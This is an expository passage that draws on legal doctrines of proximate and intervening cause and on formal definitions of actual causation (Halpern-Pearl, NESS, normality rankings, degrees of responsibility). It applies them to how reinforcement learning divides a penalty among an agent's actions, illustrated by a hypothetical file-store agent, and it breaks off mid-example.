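Another event often happens between the careless act and the harm. Lawyers call it an intervening cause, or a superseding cause if it relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. That depends mainly on whether the event was foreseeable. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a man set fire to gasoline that had escaped through a railroad's negligence. The court held that the railroad was liable if he lit the gasoline carelessly, but not if he did it on purpose.

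Courts today do not always excuse a defendant because a later act was a crime. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), recounting the history of a rescuer's claim against a cab company, described a lower court's rule that a criminal act does not break the chain of causation if the act was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks. For example, a burglary would hardly excuse a company that negligently left a door unlocked, since burglary is a foreseeable risk of doing so.

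Courts treat natural events similarly. In *Sharp v. Powell*, an English case that Simonds discusses, a man washed a van in the street during a severe frost. Ice had blocked the drain about 25 yards away, so the water spread and froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke its leg. The defendant was not liable because there was no evidence that he knew about the blocked drain.

In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009), a couple in Iowa had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about thirty-eight feet from a road. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial court dismissed the case because it considered it unforeseeable that the trampoline would end up on the road. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29 and sent the case back for trial, so the storm's role did not end the claim.

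### One careless setting, two losses

Applying these legal tests to training is only an analogy. Suppose the agent in the file store again gives every employee permission to delete contracts, which is careless because somebody may delete one by mistake. In one run, an employee mistakenly deletes a contract 100 steps later. In another, the unusually long list of permitted users triggers a previously unknown fault in a storage unit, which overheats and starts a fire two steps later. Neither loss would have occurred without the excessive permission. Assume that both losses cost the same and that the trainer gives a reward of −1 for either.

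| Test or training device | Contract deleted after 100 steps | Fire after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Arguable, since an employee's act came between | Responsible |
| Foreseeable kind of harm | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Harm within the risk | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | −0.37 | −0.98 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | −0.00003 | −0.81 |

Cardozo's test treats the two cases alike, because the company is the foreseeable victim in both. Discounting ranks them in the opposite order from the foreseeability and risk tests. With γ = 0.9, the permission's penalty is about 30,000 times as large for the fire as for the deletion. Raising γ to 1 makes the penalties equal, but no discount factor between 0 and 1 can make the penalty larger for the deletion, because discounting distinguishes the cases only by the number of steps between the permission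 and the harm.

Time does have some bearing on legal responsibility. Andrews considered remoteness in time because other causes are more likely to intervene over a longer interval. Wright notes that the first Restatement also listed "lapse of time" as a consideration in deciding whether conduct was a substantial factor. A discount factor can be a crude substitute for this reasoning. If there is a one per cent chance at each step that something unrelated takes over, the influence of an early action survives 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That figure is an average across runs, but a trainer with a record of a particular run can check whether anything unrelated took over. In this case, the employee used the permission that the agent had granted.

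Balingit (2025) makes the same point with a druggist who fails to label a bottle of poison. A mother leaves the bottle on the mantelpiece, and two weeks later her child drinks the poison. The delay is relevant but does not excuse the druggist. Jurors can easily miss this because the word "proximate" suggests the cause nearest in time or place. That is partly why the third Restatement replaced the term with "scope of liability". Perezous, the judge in a case about a head-on collision, thought it was human nature to blame whoever was closest to an accident, but warned that closeness does not establish causation.

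An expected return is a better analogue of foreseeability, because it is a forecast from the time of the decision. Suppose the permission leads to a mistaken deletion in one run out of ten and to a fire in one out of 100,000. If each counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss without discounting is 0.10001. The fire adds almost nothing to it, much as a court would disregard the fire. But if the loss from a fire is 10,000 times that of a lost contract, the fire adds 0.1 and the total is 0.2. Half of the expected loss then comes from a danger that no reasonable person would have thought of, which cannot be seen from the total alone.

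The expected return resembles the test for negligence more than the test for proximate cause. Under section 3 of the third Restatement, negligence depends on the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, weighed against the burden of precautions. Zipursky traces this test to a formula by Judge Learned Hand, under which a person should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the loss times its size L. An expected return adds up such products for every risk and also includes the benefits of the action. To apply section 29, the test for proximate cause, a court has to separate the risks and find the one that came about.

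If the trainer has seen only the run with the fire, the permission gets the full penalty for a one-in-100,000 accident when it is scored by the observed return. This is close to the hindsight that Simonds rejected. Averaging returns over many runs avoids this problem. It would also clear the speeding driver of blame for the boulder, provided that boulders hit fast and slow cars equally often.

The forecasts also differ in whose knowledge they use. A court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and reasonable care may include finding out more before acting. An agent's expected return is its own estimate, which may be wrong. *Operational Agency* (2026) comes closest to connecting the two. It proposes that courts assess foreseeability partly through an AI system's capacity to model its environment and estimate likely outcomes before it acts, and compares this to using a manufacturer's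 internal risk assessments as evidence of known hazards. On its own, such a test would favor a system that forecasts badly, so courts would still need a standard for what the system should have been able to predict.

### When the same agent acts again

Now suppose the agent itself, rather than an employee, uses the permission to delete the contract at step 101. A defendant ordinarily cannot escape liability for one careless act by blaming another of their own. The first Restatement suggests this, because one of its considerations was whether the defendant had created a situation that was harmless until acted on by forces "for which the actor is not responsible", and people are responsible for their own later carelessness.

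When a harm could have come from either of one person's two acts, one culpable and one innocent, the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore would make that person prove that the innocent act was the sole cause. The court quoted him in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California case in the CALI casebook about two hunters who fired toward a companion.

Many training methods credit each action with the change it makes in the expected return, which can shift most of the penalty to the later action. Suppose the agent deletes the contract in one out of ten runs after granting the permission, and that there was no risk before. Without discounting, granting the permission lowers the expected return from 0 to −0.1, and the deletion lowers it from −0.1 to −1, so the deletion receives nine-tenths of the penalty. If the agent always deleted the contract after granting the permission, granting it would receive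 the whole penalty and the deletion none. The division therefore depends on what the agent usually does next, even when the two recorded runs are identical.

Courts offer little guidance on how to divide responsibility for a harm among one person's actions. A defendant who commits two careless acts pays for the loss once, so a judge seldom has to decide how much of it to attribute to each act. Someone training a decision maker has to decide this because training changes the probability of each action separately.

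## Formal definitions of actual causation and the imagined cases that test them

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to write a definition of causation that covers every case, which a judge doesn't need in order to settle a dispute. They test each proposed definition on short invented stories in which the reader knows all the facts, and they revise it when it gives a verdict that almost everyone rejects.

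### Lewis's account and preemption

David Hume wrote in 1748 that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, traces the but-for test to this remark. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea. Roughly, event B depends counterfactually on event A if, in the possible worlds most like ours where A does not happen, B does not happen either. Lewis counted A as a cause of B if B depends on A, or if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B.

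The chain deals with one kind of preemption. In a story by Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin in training shoots a victim while his supervisor stands ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot. But the death does depend on the trainee's bullet being in the air a moment later, because by then the supervisor has held her fire. The bullet's flight depends on the shot, so the two links together make the shot a cause.

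There is no chain of dependence when the backup is still under way as the effect occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. At every moment before the impact, Billy's rock is on its way, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air. Her throw therefore has no chain of dependence connecting it to the broken bottle. Philosophers call this late preemption and the assassin's case early preemption.

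Following a chain of causes can also link events that we would not call cause and effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) discusses a story by the philosopher Ned Hall in which Billy is in hospital with a nonfatal disease. One dose of medicine will cure him, but two would kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and holding back kept Billy alive. But it would be odd to say that Monday's treatment kept him alive, since he would have survived without any treatment.

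### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, replaced Lewis's possible worlds with structural causal models. They published a definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. Every version is relative to a model and to a setting of its background variables, and every version has three clauses. The candidate cause can be one event or several taken together:

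- **AC1.** The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing the candidate cause changes the outcome. A contingency fixes certain other variables at chosen values.
- **AC3.** The candidate cause is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the other two clauses. Without this clause, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

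The versions differ only in AC2, which had two parts in 2001. Part (a) holds if we can fix some set W of other variables at values of our choice so that changing the candidate cause makes the outcome disappear. For part (b), we restore the candidate cause and keep W at those values. The outcome must then occur, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Without part (b), Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle, because whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw if Suzy does not throw.

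In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the original version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires one that he loaded himself:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Loading a gun that nobody fired had nothing to do with the death. But the original version lets us imagine that B shoots and C does not, and in that contingency the prisoner dies only if A has loaded the gun. Both parts of AC2 hold, so A comes out as a cause.

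The updated version strengthens part (b). The outcome must also occur when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values and the rest follow their own equations. If we stop C from shooting but let B follow his own equation, B doesn't shoot, just as in the actual case, and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. Part (b) therefore fails, so the updated version doesn't count A as a cause.

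Other counterexamples still apply to the updated version. Brad Weslake imagined a lamp with three switches, each with the positions −1, 0 and 1, which lights if at least two switches match. Two switches are at −1 and the third is at 1. The third switch matches neither of the others, so it seems to have no part in lighting the lamp. But if we imagine one of the others at 1, the lamp depends on the third switch, so the updated version counts that switch as a cause. Jonathan Livengood found a similar oddity in elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the updated version does not count the two people who voted for B as causes of A's victory. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, it does.

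These problems arise from the freedom to imagine other variables at values they never had, which the 2015 version removes. Under the modified AC2, we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can no longer imagine that B shoots, that a switch moves or that voters defect. The second part of AC2 becomes unnecessary, because restoring the candidate cause then restores what happened. Halpern proves that any cause, or part of a cause, under the modified version is also a cause under the two older ones. Under all three, any individual event that passes the but-for test is a cause.

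### Two rocks and two fires

A model with variables only for the throws and the bottle treats Suzy and Billy identically. To tell them apart, it needs variables for the hits. Let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH equal 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS equal 1 if the bottle shatters. With ¬ for "not", the equations are

SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
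|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test considers only the first two rows, and in the second the bottle shatters even though Suzy does not throw. The modified definition also considers the third row. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0, and then the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's is not, because Suzy's rock still hits without his throw, and holding variables at their actual values does not change that.

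In the third row, Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing is in the way, yet his rock does not hit. This is implausible as a forecast, but the row is there only to switch off the backup process so that we can see the effect of Suzy's throw.

In a case of overdetermination, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would be enough to burn it down, so FF = L ∨ MD. If we remove one and hold the other at its actual value, the forest still burns. Only removing both prevents the fire. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match together are one joint cause, with no other variable held fixed, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". He observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part of one. In *Anderson*, a railway fire that merged with another fire of sufficient size would be part of a cause.

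If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both the lightning and the match, then FF = L ∧ MD, and each event is a cause by itself. The older definitions also call each event a cause when either one alone would start the fire, so they cannot distinguish the two situations. A trainer may need to distinguish them, because preventing the harm requires preventing both events if each is sufficient, but only one if both are necessary.

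### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose we add a variable for "the match burned the forest without lightning", M = MD ∧ ¬L, and rewrite the equation for the fire as FF = L ∨ M. The forest still burns in exactly the same circumstances. But M is actually 0, so we may hold it at 0, and then removing the lightning prevents the fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is not even part of a cause, so the case resembles preemption rather than overdetermination.

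Halpern regards this as an advantage. He thinks someone who includes such a variable cares whether the fire came about through the lightning, and the definition reflects that interest. More generally, he thinks the definition rightly turns disagreements about causes into debates about which model better describes the world. In a shooting, for example, the side on which the bullet entered may show whose shot was fatal.

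However, evidence cannot always settle the choice of model. In *Saunders*, the driver of a rented car with bad brakes did not press the pedal, and the car failed to stop in time. Let P = 1 if the driver presses the pedal, B = 1 if the brakes work, and S = 1 if the car stops in time. If S = P ∧ B, and P and B are both actually 0, the two omissions form a joint cause of the failure to stop. A second model adds F = P ∧ ¬B, which means that the driver presses the pedal and the brakes fail, and sets S = P ∧ ¬F. F is actually 0 because nobody pressed the pedal. If we hold F at 0 and the driver presses the pedal, the car stops. In this model, the driver's omission is the only cause, as Wright argued.

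But we could instead add G = B ∧ ¬P, which means that working brakes go unused, and write S = B ∧ ¬G. Holding G at 0 makes the company's omission the only cause, as in Fischer's reversal of the argument. The car stops under the same conditions in all three models, and both added variables describe real features of the situation. The formal definition can therefore support either side of the lawyers' dispute, and it doesn't settle which is right. Wright's appeal to the order in which a safeguard operates would be a reason to prefer the first added variable, but that reason isn't part of the definition.

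Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on the range of values the model allows each variable. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose passes the but-for test, because Bob would have survived Jane's half. AC3 then rules Jane out as a cause or part of one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have died anyway, and only a change in both doses could have saved him, so Jane is part of a joint cause. Jane's action and the poison Bob received are the same in both versions, so Dyrkolbotn asks why her status should depend on an option that Julie did not take.

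A similar difficulty arises with pollution. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The companies can either dump these amounts or dump nothing:

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Verdict under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only company A is a cause |
| 50 kg | The two companies are a joint cause |

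With a threshold of 80 kilograms, the modified definition does not count company B as a cause, although its pollutant was in the water that killed the fish. Halpern concedes that the law would usually treat B as a contributing cause. Wright would count B as a cause if he treated this case like that of a small fire joining a large one, because he would describe A only as having dumped "at least" enough to kill the fish together with B's pollutant. The modified definition does not allow such a loose description of A's contribution.

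### NESS written as equations

Wright told Beckers that he was "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that structural equations can nevertheless express the NESS test, because an equation can record causal laws. For example, FF = L ∨ MD combines two laws, one for lightning and one for matches.

"Sufficient" is hard to define. In the case of the poisoned tea, someone shoots the victim before the poison works. Wright excludes the poison because the victim was not alive when it would have taken effect. Halpern objects that poisoning the tea and drinking it are still sufficient for death in the ordinary sense, since the victim dies either way. He proposed that a set of actual events is strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome even when we fix any other variables at their actual values.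 The poison fails this test if we add a variable for whether the victim dies at the time when the poison would kill. The variable's actual value is 0, and when we fix it there, the poison no longer guarantees death.

According to Beckers, this version fails in a simple case. If the trainee assassin does lose his nerve and the supervisor shoots the victim, her shot should count as a cause, and it even passes the but-for test. But given the arrangement between the two assassins, the victim dies whatever the trainee does. The death therefore needs no further conditions to guarantee it, so the supervisor's shot is not a necessary element of any set of conditions that does.

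Beckers avoids this by testing sufficiency one equation at a time. An event C is a direct NESS cause of an event E if two conditions hold for some set of other actual events:

1. C and the other events together make E's own equation produce E, whatever values the remaining variables take.
2. Without C, the other events no longer do so.

An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome. The equation for the victim's death is "the trainee shoots or the supervisor shoots", and the supervisor's shot alone satisfies it, so it is a direct cause. In the rock story, Suzy's throw leads to her hit, which leads to the broken bottle. No such chain connects Billy's throw to the broken bottle. His rock misses because Suzy's hits first, and her hit ensures that his rock doesn't hit an intact bottle whether he throws or not.

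With these chains, as with Lewis's, too many things count as causes. If Suzy does not throw, her rock does not hit, so Billy's rock does, and the bottle shatters. Her not throwing therefore counts as a cause of the shattering. To avoid this, Beckers adds a counterfactual condition. If C leads to the outcome along a certain path of variables, C is a cause only if some alternative to C would not have led to the same outcome along that path or a part of it.

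When Suzy does not throw, the path runs through both hits. If she had thrown, the bottle would have shattered along part of that path, through her hit alone, so her not throwing is not a cause. When she does throw, the path contains only her hit. If she had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered along a longer path that included Billy's hit, so her throw is a cause. The condition also correctly implies that Monday's treatment is not a cause of Billy's survival.

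The formal version still relies on a notion of causation, which was Fumerton and Kress's complaint about NESS. But it puts the causal knowledge into the equations, where other people can inspect and dispute it.

### Outcomes left to chance

All of these definitions assume that the causes of a variable, including its background noise, fix its value. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) drops this assumption. In its models, an equation may allow several values, such as "the patient recovers" and "the patient does not recover", without any hidden variable that determines which one occurs.

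Suppose that each of two treatments sometimes works, and that a patient receives the usual one and does not recover. Beckers keeps the observed result for the treatment given and considers every result that the other treatment's equation allows, so the patient might have recovered with the other treatment. For causation, he requires only that the outcome might have been different. This approach suits the earlier example of the two disks, where the records could not show how the power surge worked. A trainer with only those records can say that the file might have survived on the other disk, but has no basis for saying that it would have.

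Beckers also changes how the definition handles backup causes. He simplifies the model by deleting an arrow between two variables and letting chance take over the first variable's role. Once the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle is deleted, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and may or may not shatter otherwise. Without Suzy's throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Beckers does not allow a deletion if the first variable could still influence the second by another route. The arrow from Suzy's hit to the bottle therefore has to stay, because her hit also influences the bottle by stopping Billy's rock. A deletion must also preserve existing dependences and create as few new ones as possible.

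He bases his argument for this definition on the information that causal statements convey, not on intuitions about the examples. Someone who learns that one event depended on another learns that a causal path connects them, which helps to reconstruct the model. On his account, statements of actual causation convey the same kind of information about models slightly simpler than the best current one. The definition gives almost the same verdicts as his earlier ones.

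An agent's run is a sequence of actions, often with chance involved at each step. Formal definitions of actual causation have not yet been fully extended to such sequences. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects that it is unclear how nondeterministic causal models can represent various features of action over time, and instead builds on a logical language designed to describe sequences of actions.

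### Omissions and norms

Suppose a neighbor promises to water a plant but forgets, and the plant dies. Every passer-by's failure to water it passes the but-for test, because the plant would have lived if any one of them had watered it. Halpern examines the same problem in a hospital with 100 doctors. Billy is ill and one doctor is supposed to treat him, but nobody does. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes of his remaining ill.

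One solution is to leave the other 99 doctors out of the model. That works until someone needs to include them, for example because they are treating other patients. The alternative is to add information about what is normal. Halpern gives each possible world a rank, with higher ranks for more abnormal worlds, and allows a contingency only if its rank is no higher than that of the actual world:

| World | Rank |
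|---|---|
| No doctor has the job of treating Billy, and none does | 0 |
| One doctor has the job and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor has the job, and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| One doctor has the job, and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

We can show that the assigned doctor's omission was a cause by imagining a world of rank 1, which the rule permits. No other doctor's omission is a cause, because showing that it was would require a world of rank 3, and the rule forbids that.

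The equations alone cannot produce such distinctions. In another standard example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts. The equation for survival has the same form as the one for the forest fire, with "no poison" and "antidote" in place of lightning and match. Any definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote as it treats the match, although most people would say the antidote did nothing. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint form a joint cause of the victim's survival.

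The ranks Halpern first suggested for this story do not solve the problem. A world with either poison or antidote in the coffee has rank 1, so the actual world has the same rank as the one we must imagine, with poison and no antidote. His rule therefore allows that contingency. A later version, developed with Hitchcock, avoids the problem by letting two worlds be incomparable. The imagined world is then not at least as normal as the actual one, so the rule excludes it.

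According to Halpern, "normal" covers agreed conventions and moral rules as well as what usually happens. Poisoning coffee may be typical behavior for an assassin, but it still counts as abnormal, partly because it is wrong. Laws and technical standards can also supply norms. A seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of the death if it was below the legal standard, but people blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force.

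One objection is that this brings moral judgment into what was supposed to be a question of fact. If we must know who did wrong before we can say who caused the harm, causation cannot serve as independent evidence of wrongdoing. Modelers can also easily choose a ranking that gives the answer they want. Halpern acknowledges that they can make any claim of causation false by ranking the worlds needed to support it as too abnormal. He replies that psychologists have made some progress in identifying what people treat as normal, which limits the choice of ranking.

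Courts mostly ask about duty separately from causation. The formal approach merges the two questions, including for intervening acts. With a suitable ranking, it can excuse the railroad in *Watson* if the man lit the spilled gasoline on purpose, but it does so by classifying the spill as not a cause of the fire, even though the fire would not have happened without it. A trainer can separate the two questions by first listing every omission that made a difference and then stating which ones the agent had a duty to avoid.

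### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions so far only say whether an event was a cause. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of how much it mattered. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1),

and it is 0 if the event was not a cause. The formula relies on the updated definition, because k counts changes away from actual values, which the modified definition forbids.

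If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k = 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters must change sides before any one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In the forest fire, the lightning and the match each have responsibility 1/2 if either alone was enough to start the fire, and 1 if the fire needed both.

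These numbers need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 election. If a trainer used them directly as penalties, the total penalty for a harm would be larger when the harm required more actions.

The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose one person controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If people can split their votes, the person with one vote has responsibility 1/2, because we need to change only one variable, how the other person divides the 1,000 votes, to make the single vote decisive. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and considers alternatives, such as giving variables different weights or counting how many changes would make an event decisive.

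An agent's degree of blame depends on what it knew. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have responsibility 0. If each thinks he is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has blame 1/10.

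Responsibility and blame differ in the file store example, where backups are unusable one time in a hundred. If the agent deletes the live copy and the company loses the contract, the deletion has responsibility 1 for the loss. If the agent knew the odds, its blame is 0.01, because the deletion would have been harmless in 99 of every 100 cases it considered possible.

The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use, and when. In another example from Halpern, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The blame is 0 if we use the doctor's own beliefs at the time, but high if we use the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. It also rises if we use what the doctor believes after the death. The formula works with any of these beliefs, so someone has to choose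 which to use. If a trainer used only the agent's own beliefs, an agent that never considered a danger would receive no blame for it.

### How people judge such cases

Because authors so often appeal to intuition, psychologists have tested people's intuitions. Halpern reports that experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in 2010 gave some support to the idea that people assign responsibility roughly as the Chockler-Halpern formula does. Later work with Ro'i Zultan suggested that people also consider how many ways there are to make an event decisive, which the formula leaves out.

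Other experiments examined how norms affect causal judgments. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors do too. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist with none when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to deny that the assistant had, although the problem depended equally on each of them taking a pen.

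The effect of a norm seems to reverse when either of two events would have been enough for the outcome. In *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found that people in such cases judged an event to be less of a cause if it broke a norm. A ranking of worlds does not explain this, because the updated definition uses the same imagined world, the one without either event, to show that each was a cause. Under the ranking, either both events therefore count as causes or neither does.

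It is unclear whether a trainer should copy these judgments, which describe how people talk about causes. A penalty that depended on whether an action broke a rule might be smaller when the rule-breaking duplicated another cause of harm. The method itself is also in doubt. Clark Glymour and colleagues, whom Dyrkolbotn quotes, criticized formal theories for relying on "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible examples. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

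### Applying the definitions to larger models

A definition of causation is of little use to a trainer who cannot compute which events it counts as causes. Showing that an event was a cause under the modified definition requires finding a set of variables to hold fixed, and 40 candidate variables give about a trillion possible sets. Checking any one set is quick, but Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event was a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. Under the original definition, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

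*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with an average. It illustrates the problem with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without looking at it. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Under the modified definition, her gender was the cause, because changing it gets her the loan if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check.

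Urbaniak and colleagues sample many sets of fixed variables and compute a graded score from how often, and how strongly, such a dependence appears, instead of asking whether some set reveals one. In a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour on inexpensive hardware.

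Under certain conditions, the true score is provably positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. An estimate from samples can still miss a cause that only a few unusual sets reveal, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as the exact search. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under each change, so applying it to a long run of an agent would require building or learning such a model first.

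## How reinforcement learning divides an outcome among actions

Most reinforcement learning methods need no causal model. They estimate from many runs how the agent's choices affect its returns, and change the policy accordingly. The simplest method gives every action in a run the same signal, without dividing the outcome among them.

### Penalizing the whole run

A policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. In a neural network, these are the weights. Training tries to raise the expected return J(θ), which averages the return Z(τ) of every trajectory τ, weighted by its probability under the policy:

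J(θ) = Σ P(τ) Z(τ).

The gradient ∇J lists how steeply J rises with each parameter. Of the two factors, only P(τ) depends on θ, and ∇P = P ∇log P, so

∇J = E[Z ∇log P(τ)],

where E denotes an average over runs. P(τ) is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because θ does not affect them. With π(Aₜ | Sₜ) for the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step t, this leaves

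∇J = E[Z Σₜ ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)].

Ronald Williams published this rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992. The trainer runs the agent, computes the expression inside the brackets, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. If Z is −1, every action in the run becomes less likely, so the rule includes the whole-trajectory penalty as a special case.

This seems unfair to harmless actions, but the unfairness cancels out on average. Suppose the file-store agent compresses the old log files in 80 per cent of runs, and the company loses the contract in 10 per cent of runs whether or not it does. A single parameter, the log-odds of compressing, controls the choice. For this parameter, ∇log π is 0.2 when the agent compresses the files and −0.8 when it does not. In a typical 100 runs, the company loses the contract ten times:

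- In eight of these runs the agent compressed the files. Each contributes −1 × 0.2, for a total of −1.6.
- In the other two it did not. Each contributes −1 × −0.8, for a total of +1.6.

The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so a change in θ that raises some must lower others by the same total amount. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is therefore always zero. If every action in a state leads to the same expected return, multiplying by that return still gives an average of zero. For the same reason, rewards received before an action do not affect its expected update, so the trainer can replace Z with the return from step t onward.

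A single run lacks this balance, so if the agent compresses the files and the company loses the contract, compressing becomes less likely. There is an 11 per cent chance that all ten losses fall in runs where the agent compressed the files, which makes the total −2 instead of 0. In a run with hundreds of irrelevant actions, this noise can easily hide the effect of the few that matter.

### When finer attribution changes the goal

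A trainer who wants to maximize the expected return can get the right update on average without identifying which actions caused the outcome. Attributing the outcome more precisely reduces the variance of the update, so the agent needs fewer runs to learn the same thing.

Penalizing only the actions that caused harm can also change what the agent learns to aim for. Suppose the only copy of the contract is on an old disk that has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The agent can leave the file there or move it to a new disk that never fails, but moving it has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting it. With a reward of −1 for a loss, the expected return is −0.02 for moving the file and −0.10 for leaving it, so the agent should move it.

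Now suppose the trainer penalizes an action only if it passes the but-for test, and does not count leaving the file as an action. By that test, moving the file causes a loss only if the move corrupts it and the old disk would have survived, which happens 1.8 per cent of the time. Leaving the file never brings a penalty, so the agent learns to leave it, and the company loses the contract five times as often as it would if the agent moved the file.

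The trainer could fix this by counting the omission as a cause. It could also compare the outcome with what would have happened on the old disk, and credit improvements as well as penalize harm. Moving the file then scores +0.08 on average and leaving it scores 0, the same difference as between the original returns. The comparison is safe because the agent's choice does not affect what happens to the old disk.

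### Baselines and the advantage

A baseline is a number that the trainer subtracts from the return before multiplying by ∇log π. A baseline that depends on the state but not the action leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average of ∇log π is zero. The usual baseline is the value of the state, V(s), the expected return from that state under the current policy.

If the company loses the contract in 90 per cent of runs instead of 10, the variance of the update for compressing the log files is 0.144 per run. Subtracting the value, −0.9, reduces it to 0.0144, because most losses now produce a small update. When language models are trained on groups of attempts at the same task, the baseline is often the group's average score.

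Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterward. The advantage is the difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Using the exact advantage in place of the return gives the same expected update and removes the noise from everything that happens after the action. Compressing the log files has an advantage of exactly 0, so the update would not penalize it in any run. But the trainer can only estimate the exact values.

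### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning estimates values one step at a time. After each step, it compares the value of the old state with the reward plus the discounted value of the new one. The difference is the temporal-difference error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the method moves V(sₜ) by a fraction of it. If the values are accurate, δₜ shows how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened at step t.

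Suppose the file-store agent purges the backups in 20 per cent of runs and, independently, deletes the live copy in 50 per cent. The risk of losing the contract is then 10 per cent at the start, 50 per cent after the purge, and 100 per cent after the deletion. With a reward of −1 at the end and no discounting, the run that lost the contract looks like this:

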